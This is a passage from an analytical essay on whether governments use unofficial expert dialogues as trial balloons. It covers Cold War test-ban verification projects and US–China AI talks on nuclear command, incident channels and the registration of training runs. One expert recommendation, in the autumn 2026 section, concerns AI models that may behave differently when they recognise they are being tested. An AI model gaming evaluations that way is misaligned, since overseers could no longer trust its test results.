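Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an assistant to Perle, later said their office had opposed the project because "the NRDC's goals were totally the opposite of our own". The administration had made verification its main public argument against a test ban, and NRDC wanted to undermine that argument.

### Scientists as scouts

Von Hippel quotes Nawrocki to explain why governments leave some research to outsiders. If an agency asks its own experts whether it could verify a test ban, they may say yes, and the agency then loses an objection it might have wanted later. Officials interested in an agreement therefore sometimes welcome private research despite their misgivings. Von Hippel says they see independent scientists as "scouts mapping out technical territory" that government experts can secure quickly once they are allowed to advance.

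This resembles the case for trial balloons, but von Hippel's scouts mostly find out whether something is technically possible rather than whether the other side would accept it. NRDC learned something about both, because its instruments worked and the Soviet government allowed them in. However, no one in Washington had sent NRDC to find out, and Perle's office would have preferred not to know the results.

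Soviet scientists could be just as inconvenient to their government. In December 1987 Gorbachev said that his country could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Two months later a committee of Soviet scientists reported, in a paper it brought to a joint workshop in Florida, that it had found no technical basis for his statement.

### A warhead off Yalta

Soviet negotiators wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and the Americans, who were ahead in building them, replied that nobody could verify such limits. At their December 1987 summit, the two governments agreed to experiment with ways to verify them. Nearly two years later, Washington had done nothing to carry out that agreement, according to Cochran (1989), *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*.

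On a flight back from Nevada in the spring of 1988, Cochran and Velikhov decided to run their own test of whether radiation detectors could find a warhead on a ship. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide a real warhead over the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory. The account comes from Khariton, who told von Hippel a few years later.

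On July 5, 1989, the cruiser Slava lay at anchor off Yalta with a nuclear missile in just one of its 16 launch tubes. The Americans put a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays, on top of the tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce a ten-minute recording limit, which they had learned of only the night before, but Cochran and a colleague added "setup and calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, call the visit a display of "military glasnost", after Gorbachev's policy of openness.

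The detector found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials that make a bomb explode. The Americans had expected ordinary uranium-238 to hide the uranium-235, but saw very little uranium-238. They also found thallium-208, which meant some of the uranium had been in a reactor.

Soviet teams tried five other detectors on the ground or on ships, and two failed to find the warhead. One of those two belonged to an institute whose director had said such instruments could work from kilometres away. The most successful Soviet team used helicopters to detect neutrons from the plutonium at about 70 metres. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) identifies the equipment as a Soviet Navy system called Sovietnik. Cochran later heard in Moscow that the navy had used it to spy on American ships. Gorbachev's statement was therefore partly true, at least for unshielded missiles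 on deck.

The American government opposed the visit. At a State Department briefing in June, Cochran heard that it might set a precedent for Soviet inspections of American ships. Such inspections would undermine the US Navy's policy of never confirming or denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, and might reveal warhead designs. Navy representatives also argued that the experiment would be meaningless because a cheat could shield the warheads or keep them ashore. The scientists agreed afterwards that shielding could defeat their detectors, though Cochran thought inspectors could combine the detectors with seals on the launch tubes and checks at ports.

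### Testing, advertising or presenting a fait accompli

Soviet officials may have wanted to test intrusive access with visitors they could easily send home. Velikhov's hint in Copenhagen and the stations' initial one-year term both fit this explanation. Viktor Mikhailov, who ran an institute that measured Soviet nuclear explosions, attended the May workshop but said nothing. He was probably there to protect the weapons industry, but he could also have been judging what foreign seismologists would learn. But no Soviet document has emerged showing that anyone was asked to report what they had learned from the project about living with inspectors.

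The documents show that Soviet officials were much more interested in publicity. The July resolution directed the party's propaganda department to promote the stations, and ordered a Pravda interview with Velikhov and a television report with the American scientists. In the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the seismologists said he strongly suspected the Soviets had reasons "other than just scientific".

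A refusal the following February also suggests that officials cared about appearances. Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret site where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. A visit would have disproved this, but Central Committee staff warned that the visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the proposal was rejected. Yet that September Velikhov took members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. They took over 1,000 photographs, and nobody interfered. In 1989 he took Americans to Sary Shagan as well, so by then someone was willing to accept considerable embarrassment.

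For the seismic stations, the dates best fit a third explanation, in which Velikhov and the Americans presented the leadership with a fait accompli. Before the Central Committee voted, Velikhov had signed the agreement, DeWind had told the newspapers about it, and the equipment had reached Moscow. Refusing would have meant sending home Americans who had come to prove that Gorbachev's moratorium was verifiable. Officials accepted the project and then advertised it. By contrast, Gorbachev apparently approved the Black Sea experiment beforehand, and it supported a position that his negotiators were already taking openly.

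### What a trial reveals

If a Soviet delegate at a Track II meeting had said that his government would accept foreign seismic stations, the statement would have carried little risk. Letting the seismologists in meant a quarrel with the military. A government that intended to refuse stations in any treaty would have had less reason to start that quarrel, though it may have done so for the publicity alone. A trial is therefore better evidence of willingness than a delegate's assurance, though not proof of it.

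An experiment also reveals conditions that a negotiator drafting an inspection treaty would want to know about, but that nobody thinks to mention in conversation. Cochran admitted that he had never asked Velikhov how long the Americans could record on the Slava. The May agreement also gave no one reason to expect that the seismic stations would be switched off half the time.

The hosts may not know what they have revealed. The Americans concluded that 24 minutes of gamma-ray data showed nothing important about the warhead's design, but the Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. American weapons scientists had compared the data with a library of their own designs, and Cochran heard that they had worked out the general type of bomb.

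Moscow gave up nearly all its deniability as well. Between May 28 and July 9, 1986, it could still have said that the Academy had exceeded its authority. The resolution then instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported the agreement. Velikhov still publicly described the project as independent cooperation between scientists, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The government could have ended the project after a year, but it could not have denied letting the Americans in. A deputy commander of the Soviet Navy was among the observers on the Slava.

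The American government could deny responsibility for both projects truthfully, and the Pentagon's hostility made the denial easy to believe.

### Effects on official agreements

The seismic project's clearest effect was on Congress. On August 8, 1986, Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. The House then voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Paine, who worked for Markey and had told the Soviet side about the measure in May, thinks the measure might have passed without the project, but that the project certainly helped. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, after Reagan promised to resume talks on testing and proceed step by step.

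In 1988 the two governments jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites using CORRTEX. Reagan had first invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, according to NRDC's own status report, the month before NRDC signed anything. NRDC's project therefore did not give officials the idea, although Paine calls the joint measurements Reagan's answer to NRDC. The project may have made officials keener to go ahead. The measurements led to new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in 1990.

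Von Hippel thinks the stations showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory, and so also prepared the way for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed on-site inspections. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), who both work at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project, conclude in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* that it broke a deadlock in negotiations. The project plausibly changed opinions, but neither work cites an official who says it changed his.

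The stations outlasted the project. In an interview, *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995* (Spencer 1995), Cochran said the American government paid for new instruments right beside NRDC's, run by the same team, so that it could say it wasn't taking over NRDC's stations. Officials used deniability to adopt an idea without admitting its source.

### An idea for General Powell

Neither project met all three conditions for a trial balloon. Officials in both capitals heard about the results, but there is no evidence that a Soviet official approved the seismic idea before Velikhov and Cochran voiced it, unless Velikhov was speaking for Gorbachev in Copenhagen. The US government approved neither project. Gorbachev approved the Black Sea experiment in advance, but he could not have denied official involvement because the experiment used a Soviet navy cruiser.

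A conversation on the evening before the experiment came closer, when Cochran and other Americans talked informally with Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, about removing short-range nuclear weapons from ships. Back in Washington, Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a Soviet embassy reception that he thought Moscow would store such weapons on shore if the United States did the same. In December Powell replied by letter that this would not suit the navy's operating procedures, that reloading the weapons in a crisis could alarm people, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify it.

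Cochran doesn't say that Karpov asked him to try the idea on the Americans. If Karpov had, this would be a trial balloon with a named sender, a private carrier and a written reaction. Cochran describes the idea as one he had been urging on the Soviets himself, and he gave Powell his own impression of their attitude. He also doesn't say whether Karpov ever learned of Powell's answer.

In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take these weapons off surface ships, without a treaty or joint verification. That December, NRDC proposed in Kyiv that Americans and Russians check the dismantling of each other's warheads. According to Cochran, a Soviet general replied that his side would take part only if the American government was directly involved. The American government declined because it did not want Russians near its warheads.

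## How officials have used US–China dialogues on AI

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI unofficially for several years when their governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024. Officials on both sides could have used the unofficial meetings to test ideas, and some American officials did receive reports from those meetings. The government files are still closed, so the evidence comes from journalists, public statements and participants, and most of the participants want the dialogues to continue.

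### Weapons testing and accident investigations

The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 began discussing AI in about 2018, when one of its experts suggested it, according to DefenseScoop. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020, right after leaving the Defense Department. The two sides were then trying to write shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalls that they talked past each other until they wrote their definitions down. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform", or a word translated that way.

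The Americans found that their counterparts preferred to agree on broad principles, and used invented cases to show that principles were not enough. In one role-play about two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, an algorithm went wrong and one country's weapon accidentally hit a plane, killing a pilot from the other. The participants soon realised that in a tense moment the other country would not believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already worked hard to make its systems safe and to show others how they operated.

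The group then drafted standards for testing and evaluating military AI, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand. One part covered how to investigate accidents, such as a death or the loss of a tank or ship. The country whose weapon had failed would need to convince the other that it would find the cause and fix the problem before putting the weapon back into service. Each country would presumably investigate its own accidents, using a method both had agreed on beforehand.

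The participants describe the idea as growing out of their own scenarios. On this evidence, the standards were an expert proposal, and the American team had good arrangements for passing it to officials. A Pentagon official might well have wanted to try the idea on the Chinese before proposing it, since it would require an army to explain its failures to a rival. Someone at the Pentagon also had the opportunity to ask for this, because the team had arranged to see officials there before and after the trip. But the fact that officials heard the plan in advance does not show that they supplied any of it or even liked it.

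Officials may not need to instruct a group like this one. Shanahan had run the Pentagon's AI centre and could guess which Chinese reactions his former colleagues would find useful. If he asked about them unprompted, the Pentagon would learn as much as it would from a trial balloon. It could truthfully say that the question was his own, and historians would have no instruction to find.

The answers could be hard to interpret. The former senior official who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop remembers a discussion of acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. If he really was an official, the meeting was not strictly Track II.

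The AI agreements the two governments have announced since then do not mention weapons testing or accident investigations. The closest measure is a channel for warnings about AI incidents, which they agreed to set up in September 2026.

### Track II and the 2023 summit

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to start official talks on AI. One of the participants in Thailand, speaking anonymously, told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without Track II. The participant said the subject was so complicated that somebody first had to "set the table" and make officials on both sides comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

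This claim is about agenda-setting, and nobody says that officials had sent the experts to find out whether the other side would discuss AI. The person making it has an interest in its being true and names no official persuaded by the dialogues. The American government had plenty of other reasons to raise the subject. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) noted that the administration had made AI a signature issue with a sweeping executive order and was pressing other countries to accept norms for the military use of AI.

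The dialogues could more plausibly have made a difference in Beijing, where officials tended to suspect American proposals. They could also have reassured Americans that the Chinese would talk. If so, American officials would have learned something from an unofficial reaction before committing themselves, much as Khrushchev did from the scientists' statement on seismic stations, although the Americans would not have sent anything themselves. A memo recommending AI for the Woodside agenda and citing one of the dialogues would be strong evidence for this, and one may exist.

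### What the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed

The American organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also present it as preparation for official talks. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings a few weeks before those talks began, they wrote that both teams had worked discreetly, partly so that their governments could "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other". The teams had met regularly in neutral countries with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and held their ninth meeting in Munich on February 18, 2024.

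By then they agreed that weapons using AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and use proportionate force. They also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

In Munich, participants discussed the first six entries in a glossary, including autonomous weapons, lethality and how people and machines work together. They set the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side instead of trying to agree on one definition for each term, which might have been too vague to use. A negotiator could then see whether a Chinese promise about "autonomous weapons" would cover the weapons Americans had in mind. This seems useful, and an official would have no reason to disown it.

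Brookings also recommended that the official talks cover how human oversight of military AI could prevent unintended escalation, and how to protect hospitals, dams and power grids from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Other suggested topics were dangerous pathogens, the labelling of AI-generated content, and a way for governments to ask each other about deepfake videos that seemed to come from the other country. These recommendations were public advice to governments, but readers cannot tell from the published text whether an official had earlier tested any of them in the closed meetings.

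### Human control of nuclear weapons

The agreement about nuclear weapons is the best chance to trace an idea from an unofficial meeting to an official text. In November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on almost the same sentence at least six months earlier, but the order of events suggests that the governments did not get the idea from them.

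| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States pledges to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons |
| June 2023 | The White House announces that it will seek a global accord on the subject |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside but make no such statement |
| By spring 2024 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agree that humans must make the final decision |
| June 2024 | American officials disclose that China does not accept the American policy |
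| September 2024 | China stays out of a similar pledge by about 60 countries in Seoul |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the statement in Lima |

*Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) cites Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, for the American pledge. Scharre added that China's military had made no such promise. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a 2023 speech that the administration would try to establish a worldwide rule. Washington had therefore proposed the idea publicly before the Brookings team described its agreement with Tsinghua. The team has not said when it reached that agreement. If it was before 2022, the experts preceded the American pledge, but they might still have only been stating what American officers already took for granted.

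American officials wanted to be known for the idea and made use of China's refusal, so they had no need to send it through Tsinghua as a trial balloon. Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the National Security Council, told reporters in June 2024 that Beijing did not accept the policy (The Washington Times, 2024). GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes him as saying that all countries "should sign up to that". He was putting pressure on China, which only works if the government making the proposal acknowledges it as its own.

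Deniability would have been more useful to Beijing. Sullivan (2026) explains in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a Chinese agreement with Washington would have exposed a difference between Moscow and Beijing. If Chinese officials wanted to know what they might get in return, they could have let the Tsinghua team agree while the government held back. They could refuse in June and September, and nobody accused them of going back on their word, which fits the second condition for a trial balloon. But no testimony or document shows that an official approved the Tsinghua team's position beforehand. The Chinese experts probably needed no permission to say that a computer should not start a nuclear war, since Sullivan says it would be hard to find a reasonable person who disagreed.

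In March 2024 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said in a speech that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. Eurasia Group analysts Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan took this to mean that China agreed with the United States, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Chan still thought Beijing might be reluctant to say so explicitly, and it did not do so for another six months.

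An American official who had relied on the Tsinghua team would have known what China thought about nuclear weapons but not when it would say so, since a scholar is unlikely to know when her country's leader will find it useful to announce that position with the American president. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the governments negotiated only the "timing and context" of the statement, because each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control. This is consistent with Chhabra's remark if Beijing accepted the principle but refused to endorse it alongside Washington.

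### Testimony from the negotiators

Sullivan is the most senior person involved to have described how the statement came about. He wrote that it took "more than a year of negotiation", so the negotiation began before or around the Woodside summit. American officials were therefore already raising the matter with Chinese officials while the Brookings team was still in discussions with Tsinghua. In the same article, he called Track II talks valuable and said they should continue, but he didn't credit them with the statement. He said there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments.

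Reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed since it stayed out of the Seoul pledge. He said he couldn't speak to Chinese decision-making and that they would have to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Pressed again, he said only that the two sides had not reached the agreement at Woodside but now had. He may have been protecting a Chinese official who had argued for it, or he may not have known. A Chinese account would be more useful than another American one, but no Chinese negotiator seems to have given one publicly.

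Chinese analysts tend to credit the official talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, says that the May 2024 talks "produced" the agreement later that year. Sullivan's account makes this doubtful. He says the May meeting had no significant results and that negotiations on the statement had started months before it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety, says the governments also set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. That would be a more obvious place to agree on the wording.

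The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may still have helped. Its American members could have told Sullivan's staff that serious people in Beijing had no objection to the principle, which would have encouraged the staff to keep trying after June. Such transfer may have mattered a good deal, but it wouldn't be evidence that either government used the dialogue to test the statement.

### The Geneva talks

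On May 14, 2024, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. They stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times (2024). By most American accounts, the talks then went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the same newspaper that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

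Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more favourable account, closer to the Chinese government's. It notes that China called the discussions "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and that both sides wanted to continue. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the technology ministries. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once treated talks on climate change. If so, bringing up export controls was relevant to the talks rather than a diversion, because the controls were among the main sources of tension.

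Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team of technical experts. Scott Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues on AI, concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations (Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). Ryan Hass, who had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the official talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in his conversation with Edelman for Brookings.

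The Geneva talks suggest that governments were not making good use of Track II. Finding out what the other side wants to discuss is one of the easiest uses of an unofficial meeting, and American and Chinese experts had been meeting for five years. An official could have asked a participant to mention extreme risks in Munich that February and see whether the Tsinghua team changed the subject to chips. Either nobody did this, or the answer didn't reach the people who planned the Geneva talks, or the Tsinghua scholars had little idea of what the Foreign Ministry intended. The list of subjects that Brookings published beforehand does not include export controls.

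The failure may also have had causes that no dialogue could remove. The Chinese delegates might have raised export controls whatever the agenda, and the Americans might have known this and hoped to move past the subject. But neither government seems to have been well informed by its unofficial contacts before Geneva.

### New talks in 2026

The official AI talks then stopped for two years. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival at Davos, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Safety in China newsletter reports both appeals. If Beijing wanted to see whether the Trump administration would respond, Zhao and Fu were good choices because neither held a government post that would make the suggestion an official offer. They may equally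 have been giving their own opinion, which many Chinese experts shared. Asking for talks also carried little risk, since Beijing had said in 2024 that it wanted to continue them.

An AI model probably prompted the talks to restart. On April 7 Anthropic, an American developer, announced that its Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned Mythos when he explained on television that the two countries would discuss how to keep such models away from criminals and other non-state actors. A Chinese government think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also cited Mythos as evidence that the risks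 were growing. Both governments could see the danger themselves and did not need a Track II dialogue to learn of it.

One contact that spring looks a little more like a test. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. If someone in the Chinese government had suggested the request, officials would have learned the answer without having to ask Anthropic directly. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report the request, do not say that anyone did. A think tank interested in AI would want access to such a widely discussed model without any prompting. The think tank also asked a company for access to a product, not for an agreement between governments.

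Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, confirmed the new dialogue between the two governments on May 19 without giving an agenda. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to introduce them while the two countries were competing. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months.

### The incident channel

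Experts on both sides published suggestions in the interval, and some had begun before the summit. On May 12 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Edelman's counterpart in the dialogue with Brookings, recommended a short list of narrow subjects. Her list included exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting and early warning, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

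Four months later, on September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and within a week the two governments announced a communication channel for such incidents. The timing and the similarity are only weak evidence that the idea came from Xiao, the Chinese head of an AI dialogue. It more likely came from officials, since the Los Angeles Times reported that an emergency channel for AI had already come up at Woodside in 2023. If so, Xiao was recommending something that officials had thought of at least two and a half years earlier. She also recommended it publicly under her own name, and nothing indicates that Beijing had asked her to find out how Washington would react.

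On August 25, between Xiao's article and the Manhattan talks, representatives of Chinese ministries, local governments and think tanks held a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with Americans from the Asia Society and other organisations. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) lists AI among the subjects, along with trade and political trust. It repeats a claim by China's state broadcaster that earlier rounds, which began in 2023, had produced "a range of concrete proposals", but describes none of them.

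No account of this meeting mentions an alert system, and the reports do not identify the Americans well enough to show which of them had government contacts. The meeting would still have been a convenient place for an American official to test the idea on the Chinese, since it took place less than four weeks before Bessent proposed it and serving Chinese officials attended. The Chinese officials could themselves have asked about the forthcoming talks.

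Bessent seemed not to need deniability when he proposed an AI incident alert system to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he put the idea to the Chinese directly, that the two sides kept export controls out of it, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The proposal was already in the newspapers by then, so a refusal would have been public. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. He may have learned China's answer privately beforehand, or he may have thought a refusal would do him little harm. The proposal required neither government to open its data centres or declare how it was training its models, so American companies and members of Congress had less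 to object to.

Chinese officials were more careful than the Americans. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. On September 24 the Commerce Ministry said only that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Its statement did not mention an alert system, and Beijing announced its agreement only after Xi's state visit to Washington had ended. Beijing therefore kept the option of refusing for several days after the Americans had given it up, without using an unofficial messenger.

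As the summit closed, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had ended without a formal agreement on AI. But that weekend Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to establish a dialogue and an incident channel. The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that the countries would also speed up work on communications for military crises.

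Using the trade talks to discuss AI may have made earlier Track II contacts less useful. The American team in Thailand had briefed the Pentagon, and the National Security Council and the State Department had led the Geneva talks. In 2026 the Treasury was in charge, so a participant who wanted to pass on what she had heard in Beijing would need to know whom to call at the Treasury.

### Views of former negotiators

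Before the Washington summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. The first was seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

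Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, found mostly through professional contacts, is not representative, and the former officials may be too pessimistic after years of difficult meetings. Even so, if the people who take trial proposals to Beijing expect more success than officials do, they may also read more encouragement into a polite answer. Officials would have to allow for this when reading their reports.

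Kimmel advises governments to "get closer to the margins of the Track II AI dialogues" and to tell AI experts which gaps in the governments' knowledge need filling. This would be a first step toward using the dialogues for trial balloons, since officials would be deciding what the experts asked. Kimmel presents it as something governments should start doing, which suggests that Kimmel, a diplomat, had not often seen colleagues send ideas through these dialogues. Other officials may have done so without telling Kimmel.

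Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks let the United States see China's progress and failures in AI (Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also mentioned learning about vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. She was discussing official talks, but an unofficial meeting could serve the same purpose. A Chinese participant who suspected this would have good reason to avoid detailed questions about data centres.

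### Agreements in the autumn

In October, experts at a Brookings event discussed what the next official talks might cover. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, starting with material already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended technical exchanges on testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported their suggestions at length, so any Chinese official could read them without a briefing from a Track II participant. Chan also said that a "green light from the top in China" mattered. Until then, a Chinese expert's interest in an idea gave the Americans little evidence of whether officials would take it up.

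On November 10 Bessent said that the official dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In May Singer had called for talks on testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander had done so in July, and Xiao had made a similar suggestion the day before Bessent spoke. Their advice may have reached the Treasury, or officials who had spent months dealing with Mythos may have arrived at the same agenda on their own. Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue. He described the agenda to experts at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial dialogues.

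A week later the talks were still due to take place that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Officials might want to test such details informally. For example, a government might not want to officially propose that it would have to report an accident at one of its own companies within a day.

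Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which leaves the scope unclear. The second phrase could exclude a drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish.

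The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by early 2024 that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight, so the sequence is the same as with nuclear weapons. Again, official statements offer a simpler explanation. Zhang Jun had called for human control of weapon systems at the United Nations in March 2024, and Biden and Xi had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, proposed building on the Biden–Xi agreement in two ways that Bessent did not mention, by working out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks and by bringing in Britain, France and Russia.

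## Whether training-run registration and AI inspection were tested this way

None of the AI agreements that Washington and Beijing have announced would require training runs to be registered or let inspectors into data centres. Experts have discussed both ideas at unofficial meetings, mostly in private. The IDAIS scientists published what they agreed on, so their statements are the best place to look for signs that an official was using the meetings to test either idea.

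### What the scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued its first statement in October 2023, after a meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford, and recommended registration of powerful models (IDAIS, 2023). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, extended the recommendation to training runs. A meeting in Venice produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The organisers' *International Dialogues on AI Safety* summarises a fourth statement, from Shanghai.

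| Meeting | Registration | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | "Mandatory registration" of models above a capability threshold, under domestic law | Governments monitor large data centres, and independent auditors examine developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Domestic registration for AI models and training runs" above a threshold | An "international audit" of each country's regulations, which decides its access to global markets |
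| Venice, September 2024 | An international body ensures that states adopt model registration | Independent audits of developers. In future, states might verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not in the organisers' summary | An international body coordinates standards and verification for red lines that AI must never cross |

The first two statements propose much less than a register that a rival could read. Under either, American companies would report their models to the US government and Chinese companies would report theirs to the Chinese government, but neither government would learn anything about the other country's models. The international audit in the Beijing statement applies to a country's rules, so auditors could presumably do much of the work by reading regulations and interviewing regulators, without entering a data centre.

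At a summit in Seoul two months after he signed the Beijing statement, Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed out that a developer could escape purely domestic registration by spreading its training across borders. He called for international reporting by AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). For example, if two countries each required registration above 10^26 operations, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 equally between them and register nothing, because each country would host only 0.75 × 10^26.

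Of the four texts, the Venice statement comes closest to international inspection. The scientists wanted research into ways for states to check safety claims by developers and "potentially other states". They listed independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into chips. The word "potentially" makes the idea of states checking one another tentative. Somebody in Venice may have objected to it, or the scientists may just have thought the methods weren't ready. The second explanation is plausible. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief from the secretary-general's scientific advisers, concludes that nobody can yet examine the inner workings of a frontier model well enough to prove its properties to another party. The advisers thought that checking computing hardware was more promising.

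### Signatories and officials

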